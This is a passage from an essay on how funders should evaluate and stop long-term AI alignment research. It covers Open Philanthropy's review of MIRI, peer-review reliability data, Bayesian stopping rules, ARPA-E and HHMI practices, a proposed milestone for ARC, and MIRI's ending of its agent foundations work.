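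A team with a worthless agenda could also predict that reviewers wouldn't understand it, so a funder has to test that prediction. The reviews allow a partial test. Reviewers recognised good work from MIRI when it resembled work they knew, as Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did. If the reviewers had lacked only time, someone with much more time should have been persuaded. Dewey had worked with MIRI before, had a background in alignment research, and spent 100 hours on the question, but he remained unconvinced.

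Soares was surprised by this and partly blamed himself. Dewey had asked which specific failure would occur in an AI system if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and the draft revealed many misunderstandings. A funder could ask for such a draft at the beginning. Before anyone gave a verdict, the reviewer would state the case for the agenda and the team would correct it until both agreed it was accurate. That would take a few days, and afterwards the team could hardly claim that the reviewer had missed the point.

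### Whether MIRI sent the wrong papers

After the foundation published its verdict, the critic who later lost the bet argued that MIRI had made a surprising error. Because people already doubted the technical quality of its work, he said, MIRI should have sent whatever would look best to academics. He thought the simplest explanation for the reviews was that MIRI wasn't doing much good research, and that blaming poor communication made MIRI sound like a mystical tradition.

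Soares replied that he had sent what MIRI considered its most important results of 2015, as the foundation had asked. He also thought that he and the foundation had misunderstood each other. When he forecast poor reviews, the foundation took him to mean that the outside reviewers' opinions would be weak evidence. He had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's ability. The proof in the paper on asymptotic convergence had taken less than a week. MIRI's interest was in the finding that the obvious ways of respecting logical relations and of learning from patterns are incompatible, which led it to logical induction. Soares had considered the two papers one result, but reviewers judged each separately.

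MIRI had also offered a paper on how agents can learn to predict equally capable agents, which it expected academics to like more. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, co-wrote it, and a leading AI conference published it. Soares thought it had at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. The foundation left the paper out because it did not meet the foundation's other criteria.

Those criteria partly explain the dispute. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection tilted towards newer staff because it wanted to know whether MIRI's next hire would be productive. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have contributed to. This was a sensible sample for deciding whether to pay for four to six new researchers, but many donors read the verdict as a judgement of what MIRI had achieved as an institute, for which the sample was less suitable.

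The comparison with a graduate student also caused an argument. One reader called it bemusingly unfair. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright student, told to work on AI safety and left alone for one to three years, produced what MIRI had. He cared about whether MIRI was building a useful theory, and had taken the comparison to be about how hard the theorems were. Another participant quoted the reviews to show that several reviewers had judged the theory too, asking why these definitions were the right ones and whether the setting matched the problem MIRI said it was working on. The first reader accepted much of this. He said the remaining disagreement was about teams that can't clearly explain the value of their work. He tended to give them the benefit of the doubt, while the foundation suspected that there might not be much value to explain.

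### Dewey's second assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of agent foundations, after he and others had spent more than 100 further hours trying to write down the case for it. He found their more detailed versions unpersuasive and unlike MIRI's own views, so he settled on a simple one. In that version, people won't be able to intervene once some advanced AI systems are capable enough. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many design mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so researchers should work out such an account first.

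Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to the systems people build. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or fix it. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power, and it didn't seem to have been applicable to any real system. He also noted that few AI researchers had become strong advocates for the agenda.

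Because of these doubts, he saw roughly a 20% chance that mature agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it looked more promising to train a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. If that worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add.

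That cut is Dewey's allowance for the possibility that alignment is easy and other methods are enough. A funder who multiplied his 10% by the chance that alignment is hard would apply the discount twice. The 20% is closer to the number the formula needs, though it still combines the chance that the theory is applied with the size of the benefit.

Dewey did not think a shortage of supporters was decisive. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the computer scientists' indifference the same way, for two reasons. Their descriptions of MIRI's papers were thoughtful and mostly accurate, which he would not expect from people who had dismissed the work for social reasons. AI researchers had also responded well to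 other problems that MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values.

Soares called Dewey's summary decent but corrected some of it. He didn't expect most design flaws to cause a catastrophe, and thought a serious one would most likely result in a system that didn't work. He worried about early choices that look small and are hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and that decision was still causing security holes decades later. He accepted that AIXI had had limited influence. His model for useful theory was Bayesian probability, which helps engineers justify and analyse methods that don't follow it exactly.

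In the exchange, Dewey wrote that attempts to apply a complete axiomatic theory to a real AI system would be very informative, and were the most likely way for him to become more confident in the agenda. He reasoned that if the theory will apply to advanced systems, some early part of it should apply to current ones. A funder can use this as a milestone set by a sceptic, and MIRI wouldn't have needed anyone to share its intuitions to reach it.

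Dewey still wanted someone to fund the work, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its theory would apply, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The 20-year condition, ten years on

Half of the advisers' 20 years have passed. Developers built today's leading AI systems with deep learning, and the condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2016. So far, engineers don't use MIRI's theorems to design these systems, which is what the advisers expected if the condition held.

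In 2016 Soares traced most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to two disagreements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was easier for basic research to change which kind of transformative AI comes first, and harder to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons. The evidence so far supports the advisers on the first point, since ten years of such research have not moved the leading developers away from deep learning. MIRI would say that it was tiny and that a much larger effort might have done better.

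The second disagreement is still open because it is close to the question of whether alignment is hard. Dewey's preferred approach became mainstream, in that developers now rely heavily on methods such as RLHF. That doesn't show the approach will be enough for superhuman systems.

The advisers' most successful judgement was therefore a forecast about AI in general, which they could have made without reading any of the five results. Amodei and Olah were deep-learning researchers, so they had good reason to expect a lot from the field. The forecast was still useful to MIRI's funder because it was about a specific technology and period. A funder can check such a forecast over time, but can't do the same with a statement that an agenda has "little potential".

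### How far reviewers agree in other fields

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The researchers calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from chance or differences between reviewers. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

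Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

By this formula, a funder needs 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". MIRI's papers had three or four reviewers each, and at the Norwegian rates four reviewers would give a reliability of 0.47 to 0.62. The overall verdict on MIRI was probably more reliable than that, since it drew on several papers and a day of discussion.

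Averaging reviewers' scores removes only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If every reviewer believes that alignment will turn out to be easy, or that deep learning will soon reach its limits, a panel of 14 will agree closely and be just as wrong as a panel of two. Shared errors are the bigger danger for research that pays off only if alignment is hard, because the people with the best technical credentials often share a view of how AI will develop.

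Experts chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject also disagreed more, with scores about 15% further apart than average, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, though the gap was only about 13% of the average. That fits the idea that reviewers agree more easily about work they can check. Stable habits, such as a reviewer's scores being unusually variable, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder would gain little by finding and dropping inconsistent reviewers.

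Reviewers also agree least about the best applications, where funders most need agreement. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Chance explains part of this gap. If a quarter of all scores cleared the bar, reviewers scoring at random would agree about most rejections and few acceptances. Pairs with more expertise did no better. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues copied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications that had all eventually won funding, and found essentially no agreement on which were better.

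Reviewers can agree closely without being able to tell which application is best if they give nearly all of them high scores. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reported very high agreement among the expert reviewers of a large European Union grant scheme, but the applications generally scored high. The Norwegian reviewers also seemed to agree closely, since the average review was only about 0.6 points from its application's mean score on a seven-point scale, yet the reliability of a single review was low.

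Reviewers' record is even weaker at predicting success, which none of these figures measures. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a literature survey that concluded peer review is at best a weak predictor of later research performance.

Reviewers may also be biased against unusual ideas. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported an experiment at a medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals and to those closer to their own expertise. Clinical trials eventually correct reviewers' mistakes in medical research, but agent foundations has no such correction. MIRI also deliberately chose problems that fitted academic fields badly, so both effects could have lowered its scores. How large they were in MIRI's case is unknown.

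### Choosing 60 projects out of 800

The Alignment Project, the fund led by UK AISI, faced the same difficulty with hundreds of agendas. Its first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. It then worked with those applicants on their budgets, plans and theory of change (how the research would lead to safer AI). Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, a moderation board also considered them, and 60 won funding.

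The first cut removed about seven in eight applications. If reviewers of alignment research are like those in other fields, who agree most about what to reject, this was probably the more reliable step. Two panels might differ considerably on which 60 of the remaining 101 to choose.

Asking applicants to improve their theory of change makes relevance easier to judge, and addresses a weakness of the MIRI review, in which one adviser had to guess why a paper was meant to matter. It also means the reviewers read a case the funder had helped to write. Of the five criteria, feasibility and actionability could count against research that offers nothing usable unless alignment is hard. The fund did support some theory, so these criteria did not exclude all such work.

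John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, doubts that public funding can work in this field and would prefer no funding to government funding. One major reason is that he expects the money to speed up AI capabilities. Another is that he thinks the typical researcher in a field, not the best one, determines which work becomes influential. If money attracts many people whose projects sound relevant but are useless, he expects them to soon make up most of the field and set its standards. Officials who don't understand the subject will then consult an expert, who will usually be one of these people. In cancer research, clinical trials still show which treatments work, but he argues that alignment has no comparable signal and that the problems with the worst feedback are the most likely to be deadly.

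He worried mainly about politicians. He thought alignment's funders so far had generally understood the problem well enough to tell more useful projects from less useful ones. Someone who had talked to those funders disagreed, saying most AI safety grants were based on superficial markers because grantmakers rarely looked closely at the technical details. The same person pointed to France, whose publicly funded mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields medals. Another participant replied that checking the mathematics is enough for a mathematical paper but not for one on alignment.

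This reply is the better one, and it is why the French example isn't reassuring. Public funders have a good record in subjects where quality is most of what matters. For hard-world research they also need to judge relevance well, and the Alignment Project's procedure doesn't show whether its reviewers can. UK AISI employs alignment researchers, though, which makes it a better judge than the officials Wentworth had in mind. It could measure part of the problem cheaply by sending a sample of the 101 shortlisted proposals to a second set of reviewers who hold a different view of how hard alignment is, and asking them to score relevance assuming alignment is hard. If the two sets still chose very different projects, they would be disagreeing about the research rather than the future of AI.

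## How a deadline for stopping works

Expert reviewers can help a funder decide whether to make a grant. It is harder to decide whether to extend the grant when the team has missed its milestone and asks for another year, because by then the funder knows the researchers, has defended the grant to colleagues and has heard a good explanation for the delay. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which funding or work ends. Setting one lets the funder make the decision before any of this happens.

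### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a funder gives an agenda a probability p of being tractable, meaning that its methods can reach the goal with the money and time in question. If the agenda is tractable, the team has a chance h of reaching its next milestone in any given year. If it isn't, the team never reaches the milestone. After n years without success, either the agenda is tractable and the team has been unlucky every year, which had a probability of p(1 − h)ⁿ, or the agenda is intractable, which had a probability of 1 − p. Bayes' rule then gives the funder's new belief that the agenda is tractable:

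belief after n years = p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p]

The table starts from a belief of 20%.

| Years without success | Belief if h = 50% | Belief if h = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 18% |
| 2 | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 10% |

Three years without success should nearly end a funder's confidence in an agenda that was expected to succeed within a year or two, but should only slightly lower it for one with a 10% chance each year. Missing a deadline is therefore a good reason to stop only if the researchers have said how soon to expect success. A team that promises a result "eventually" has in effect chosen a small h, and can fail for a long time without giving anyone much reason to change their mind.

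The formula assumes that an intractable agenda never reaches the milestone. If it had a 20% chance of reaching it each year, perhaps because the milestone is too easy, one missed year at h = 50% would lower the belief that the agenda is tractable from 20% to about 14% instead of 11%.

Funders are usually unsure about h as well. Suppose the 20% consists of a 10% chance that the agenda is tractable and fast (h = 50%) and a 10% chance that it is tractable and slow (h = 10%). After three missed years, the funder should still give it about a 10% chance of being tractable, mostly because it could be slow. But the chance of success in the next year has dropped from 6% to 1.5%. This drop matters more for renewal than the fall in the chance of tractability, because another year's grant pays only for the coming year.

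### When another year is worth paying for

The economists Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, used the same updating rule to work out when an investor should abandon a research project that either produces one prize or nothing. The efficient policy is to continue as long as

belief × h × value of the prize ≥ cost of the year

The investor only needs to look one year ahead. The belief can only fall until the prize arrives, so if this year isn't worth its cost, no later year will be either.

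Suppose a team costs $2 million a year, the milestone is worth $40 million to the funder, and h is 50%. The funder should then continue while its belief is at least 10%. If its belief starts at 20%, it pays for the first year, pays for a second when its belief has fallen to 11%, and stops when its belief reaches 6%. If h were 10%, the first year would cost $2 million for an expected value of $0.8 million, so the funder shouldn't start. A slow agenda therefore needs a more valuable milestone. If the milestone were worth $200 million, the threshold would again be 10%, but the funder's belief would take eight years to fall below it.

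The chance that alignment is hard affects only the value of the prize. A funder who halves their estimate of that chance halves the value, and so needs a belief of 20% to continue. They should still learn exactly as much from a missed year.

A funder can also use the rule to respond to the most common excuse, that the work is harder than it looked and needs more time. A team that says this is lowering its own estimate of h. If the funder accepts that h was 25% all along, the first missed year should have lowered its belief to 16% rather than 11%, but the belief needed to justify another year rises from 10% to 20%. The funder would have continued before hearing the excuse, but should now stop unless the team can also show that the prize is bigger than previously thought.

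Ending a grant often breaks up a team that took years to assemble, and the funder may want that team back if another group finds a missing idea or new evidence suggests that alignment is hard. If keeping the team together is worth $1 million a year in itself, the funder in the example needs a belief of only 5% and should pay for a third year. Keeping the team together has this value only if the members would otherwise scatter and wouldn't do equally useful work elsewhere.

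Short AI timelines are a reason to stop sooner. A milestone is usually one step of several, and a result that arrives after developers have built the dangerous systems is worth nothing. If each year's delay cuts the prize's value by a fifth, the $40 million becomes $32 million after a year, the required belief rises to 12.5%, and the funder should stop after one missed year instead of two. Better research tools are also a reason to stop sooner. If AI systems raise h to 80%, one missed year lowers the belief from 20% to under 5%.

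### When the researcher reports the progress

All this assumes that the funder knows what the team did and found. But researchers report their own progress, and they want the next grant. Bergemann and Hege noted that researchers may hold back bad news because they are overconfident or because they want to prolong the search.

In their model, an entrepreneur can spend an investor's money on the project or divert it to private ends. (In an alignment nonprofit, the money would more likely go to attractive theorems that don't bring the goal closer.) An entrepreneur who diverts the money enjoys it and can also raise another round, because the untested project looks as promising as before. Success ends the funding, so the entrepreneur will work honestly only for a share of the prize worth more than the grants still to come. The investor has less to offer as the belief that the project can succeed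 falls, and so releases money more and more slowly. Funding ends at a belief twice as high as the efficient one, since the expected return has to cover both the investor's cost and what the entrepreneur could gain by diverting the money. In the example above, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, and an agenda that should get two years of funding would barely get one.

Bergemann and Hege also found that the project is worth more when the investor can't see how the entrepreneur used the money. If both sides know that the entrepreneur diverted last year's money, they know that nobody has tested the project, so the entrepreneur can ask for the same round again. An investor who can't see this assumes that the work was done, becomes less confident in the project, and stops on schedule.

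The deadline should stay fixed regardless of how the team spent the year. A theory group can truthfully say that it never really tried to reach the milestone because something more interesting came up. If that reason extends the deadline, the group can give it every year. The funder should still find out what happened.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs, of which outsiders can see only the second. With a single deadline for the whole project, a researcher who still lacks the first breakthrough when time is running short stops working and waits for the deadline. If the funder instead threatens to fire anyone who hasn't reported a first breakthrough by some date, everyone reports one, whether or not they have made it. The paper cites a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false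 reports, most often in estimates and status updates.

Under their best contract, the funder guarantees the money until a soft deadline and then asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. A researcher who says yes gets a short, hard deadline for the second. One who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random at any moment until the researcher reports progress. Falsely saying yes is unattractive because the researcher would then have to make two breakthroughs in the short time meant for one. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough wants to say so, because staying silent risks termination.

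Green and Taylor also found that the funder gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome to submit, and by making the first stage moderately harder than the second. For complex projects that the funder can't inspect, they recommend tolerating some slippage.

In this model, everyone knows from the start that the project is good. A fully informed funder would never end it, so the deadline exists only to keep the researcher working. The case for a deadline therefore doesn't depend on the funder losing confidence in the project, and a funder who is also unsure whether the agenda is tractable has a second reason to set one.

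Feng, Westerfield and colleagues modelled projects that suffer setbacks. They found that a sponsor who cannot commit to a random choice between cancelling and extending ends up granting more time. Few foundations would end a grant by lottery, but Green and Taylor suggest that a funder could do something close to it by secretly drawing a random final date in advance. They see US science agencies' vague warnings about late reports as a kind of soft deadline.

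These models fit alignment research imperfectly. In both, everyone can see the final success and the researcher gets a share of it, but a hard-world agenda may not show its final benefit for decades. The hard deadline therefore has to require a result that outsiders can check, such as a working estimator. Researchers who choose this work for modest pay are also more likely to be too hopeful than dishonest. Random probation does little to correct sincere optimism, but a figure for h that the researcher wrote down two years earlier helps to correct it.

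### An agency that stops projects

The best numbers on early stopping come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy technology. Its founding law requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The assessment's chapter *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* used the agency's internal records from its first six years, when awards averaged $2.3 million. Every quarter the directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and might not recover.

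Directors ended 25 of 440 projects early, about 6%. That share may have grown later, because by the chapter's count only 234 projects were complete at the end of 2015. On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, since the database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date.

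The ratings may explain why directors were patient. A project rated red had a 66% chance of still being red the next quarter, a 29% chance of improving to yellow and a 5% chance of improving to green. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter. Stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended roughly seven times as many projects as the directors did, including some that recovered and ran to their planned end. ARPA-E had no such fixed rule, which the National Academies committee thought sensible because a principal investigator's illness can also turn a project red.

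In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney, who had analysed the data for the committee, found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or schedule had been cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. We would expect this if staff were cutting the right projects. But cuts might also disrupt good work, and nobody knows what the cancelled projects would have produced.

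Programme directors at ARPA-E find it easier to stop a project because they can move its money to a more promising one. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, explained in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that closing a project is a personal risk for the director, because the project's leader may be a peer or a future employer. Alignment theory is a much smaller field than energy technology, so its grantmakers are even more likely to know the people whose work they might end. A foundation could copy ARPA-E at no cost by letting a grantmaker who ends a hard-world grant spend the balance on other hard-world research.

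The evidence carries over to only some alignment research. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argued that ARPA-E's methods need a mission with quantifiable goals and sub-goals, and don't suit basic research. One ARPA-E programme asked for energy storage at a projected $100 per kilowatt-hour. They doubted that the methods would work for a US initiative to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. ARC's contest with sampling is closer to the storage programme, since it has a number to beat. The goal of understanding neural networks is closer to the brain initiative, and so is agent foundations, where a red or green rating would mostly record the grantmaker's opinion of the agenda.

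### A funder that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biology, does almost the opposite. It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction whenever they like, and usually renews them at least once. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prize winners depended mainly on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically pays for a defined project for three to five years and is much less forgiving at renewal. Because the institute had picked people who were already doing better, Azoulay and his colleagues gave more weight to prize winners with similar records and compared how much each group changed.

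After their appointment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and about 97% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. The increase at both extremes suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks, which is harder to explain by the institute simply choosing scientists who were already outstanding.

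For three years after the appointments, the two groups had about the same output. The difference appeared only after four or five years, so a funder who had judged the programme at year three would have seen no benefit from the money.

The institute does end appointments, but late. It ended 15.5% at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's output had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. Those who lost their appointment kept some funding for two more years so they could look for other money without closing their laboratory.

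An alignment funder can take only limited lessons from this. The institute's scientists had far more money than NIH-funded researchers and did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that the institute's detailed feedback takes elite reviewers a lot of time. Biologists also learn from their experiments whether an idea works, even when their funding is secure. Alignment theorists mostly lack that correction, and their papers can collect citations even if the agenda would never help.

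The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because ARPA-E stops projects while the Howard Hughes institute keeps people. A Howard Hughes biologist whose idea fails can start another under the same appointment. A funder can therefore be strict about an agenda but generous to the team, for instance by promising members two years of salary after the agenda ends to work on whatever they think best. This also makes it easier for researchers to admit failure. Such a promise is harder to arrange for an organisation like ARC or the MIRI of 2016, which exists largely to pursue one agenda.

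The economic theories differ on what a funder should commit to. Bergemann and Hege favour an investor whose funding is bound to end. Gustavo Manso's theory, which underlies the Howard Hughes study, recommends a funder who promises *not* to stop after poor early results, even when stopping would look sensible at the time. A funder can do both by choosing one date, leaving the team alone until then, and ending the funding on that date.

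The biologist Mario Capecchi worked under roughly these terms by accident. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent almost all of the grant on it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong data when the grant came up for renewal. He had the data within four years, the reviewers wrote "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and he later shared a Nobel prize. One case proves little, but it shows that a researcher can have a firm deadline for results and complete freedom about methods.

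### Applying this to ARC's 6 to 12 months

Christiano gave funders a rare chance to use these tools when he announced his return to ARC. He wrote that ARC's technical bet is now specific enough to be proved wrong, and that if it fails, ARC has a "significant probability" of finding out in 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in 2027.

Christiano was describing the chance that ARC discovers its failure if it is going to fail. He gave no estimate of h, the chance that it reaches a milestone if it is going to succeed. He put the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at 10%. If "significant" means 50%, and a year passes without anyone finding a reason to think ARC will fail, the funder's estimate of success should rise from 10% to 18%. If instead ARC had a 50% chance of reaching some milestone that year, given that it was going to succeed, and didn't reach it, the estimate should fall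 to 5%.

A funder should insist on a milestone, because a group with no results after a year can always say that its approach hasn't been refuted. ARC will also learn most of the bad news first. Christiano did not say what observation would count as failure, but ARC's published ladder of problems suggests one. His riskier bet is on automated search, so the milestone has to involve a trained network and a method that finds the explanation automatically.

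By the end of the twelve months, ARC should have a method that builds an explanation of a trained network using about as much computation as training took, and that uses the explanation to match the accuracy sampling reaches with the same amount of computation. It could do this on a very wide two-layer network with a trained second layer, or on its public 432-parameter model with the check on noisy copies that ARC proposed. If it has done neither, the year counts as a failure, even if ARC has better estimates for random networks or an explanation that researchers worked out by hand. The wait should end early if someone argues convincingly that some ordinary training method produces networks whose explanations take far more computation to find than the networks took to train.

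How far the funder's belief should fall after a miss depends on figures ARC hasn't given. If the milestone is as demanding as the one in the earlier example, which a successful agenda would hit 80% of the time and a doomed one 20%, a miss lowers the funder's belief from 10% to just under 3%. If a successful agenda would hit it only 40% of the time, and a doomed one still 20%, the belief falls only to about 8%, and the funder would have little reason to stop. The funder should ask ARC's researchers for their own numbers before the period ends. Researchers who expect to need three years should say so then, because after a miss it would sound like an excuse.

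The rule should compare another year of the research with what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere in AI safety. If a funder instead puts a dollar value on preventing an AI takeover, that value is so large that almost any belief justifies another year. If all of the 0.4 points of takeover risk that Christiano expects ARC to remove came from the ambitious plan, a fall from 10% to just under 3% would leave about 0.1 points. ARC would then be a worse choice than an alternative that removed 0.2 points for the same resources, though it had been twice as good a year earlier.

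If ARC hasn't reached the milestone by the end of the year, the funder can ask the researchers, as in Green and Taylor's contract, whether they have found a way to extract structure from trained networks, even if they can't yet turn that structure into an estimate. If they say yes, they get six months to release an estimator that outsiders can run. If they say no, the funder renews one quarter at a time without promising another, and if the funder decides to stop, it pays for the staff's next project.

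## What happened when agendas stalled or were stopped

ARC's twelve months run into 2027, so nobody knows yet whether its funders will act on the result. Other organisations have already had to decide what to do about long-term alignment research that was late or disappointing. Several had publicly stated a goal or deadline, and most later explained what they did.

### Open Philanthropy's condition for MIRI

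When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it wrote down when it might stop. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, but was "unlikely to continue renewing support to MIRI 2-3 years from now" unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To pass that review, MIRI would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from its newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new positive impact.

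This resembles a stopping rule, but MIRI could hardly have failed it outright, because the foundation didn't say what would make a stronger case, and almost anything could count as "some other kind" of impact. The foundation already credited MIRI with inspiring other researchers and helping to start other organisations, so a new example might have been enough.

In October 2017, before the date came, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, extending it past the period the foundation had named. It did so mainly because of the enthusiastic review of logical induction. It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

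One enthusiastic reviewer is weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. If a worthless agenda impresses one reviewer in twenty (an invented figure), a funder who asks ten reviewers has about a 40% chance of finding at least one who is impressed. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was comparably excited. It also said it wouldn't normally make such a grant based on one review, and claimed only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

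Open Philanthropy did not cite the condition in its reasons for the later grants. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it awarded $2.65 million over two years, saw the pros and cons much as before, and based the amount on a committee's combined judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020 for its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million. Good Ventures (2020), the foundation that supplied the money, dates that grant to February 2020 and lists it at $6.2 million, perhaps because Open Philanthropy added to it later, as it had in 2019. The four grants total $14.6 million.

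### MIRI gives up its main project

In the meantime, MIRI's main work had shifted to a set of new research directions it began in 2017. Soares later described the part he was most excited about as an attempt to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains today's networks. MIRI had told its supporters that it was looking for new foundations for optimisation, and for parts of thinking that could be transparent. Nobody could tell from these topics when the work had failed.

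Outsiders couldn't follow the work closely either, because MIRI had decided to share less of its research by default, as its *2018 Update* (2018) explained. This made MIRI's main project harder to evaluate, after Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate.

The one public warning came in December 2019, when MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointment with the concrete results. The largest grant came two months later. The committee's members may have known more about the private work than the public did, but the foundation didn't mention it in its short explanation.

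A year after that warning, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because they thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares wasn't sure whether they had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

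The decision took almost four years. MIRI's leaders made it themselves, and they mentioned no date or test that they had set beforehand.

MIRI's leaders were still unusually candid. In Bergemann and Hege's model, researchers who depend on an investor have an incentive to prolong the search, but MIRI's leaders announced their failure without any funder forcing them to. The terms of MIRI's funding probably helped. Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support, so MIRI could drop the project without returning any money. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and it didn't hold a fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before appealing to donors.

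Because MIRI kept the work secret, researchers elsewhere with a similar idea still can't find out what it tried, and nobody outside can judge which of Soares's three explanations is right. A funder who agrees to pay for private research could ask for a confidential account of what went wrong if the work ends, and have someone independent read it.

### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

Agent foundations, the older agenda that Open Philanthropy had reviewed, continued on a smaller scale. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now mainly wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the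 leaders had expected.

In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. On that forecast, research that needed another nine years would have only about an even chance of being ready in time.

One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent. They agreed that communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term was in research. They wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply to safety standards.

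MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI called the team's work "stellar", but as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about whether this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

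MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and pursued it for about eleven years. No single result led to the agenda's end. The January update said that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. But the judgment that the work was too slow also depended on how fast AI was improving, and most of the new evidence MIRI cited was about that. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected.

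The advisers' 20-year condition of 2016 had rested on a similar worry about time, but MIRI's leaders disagreed with them about what to do instead. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

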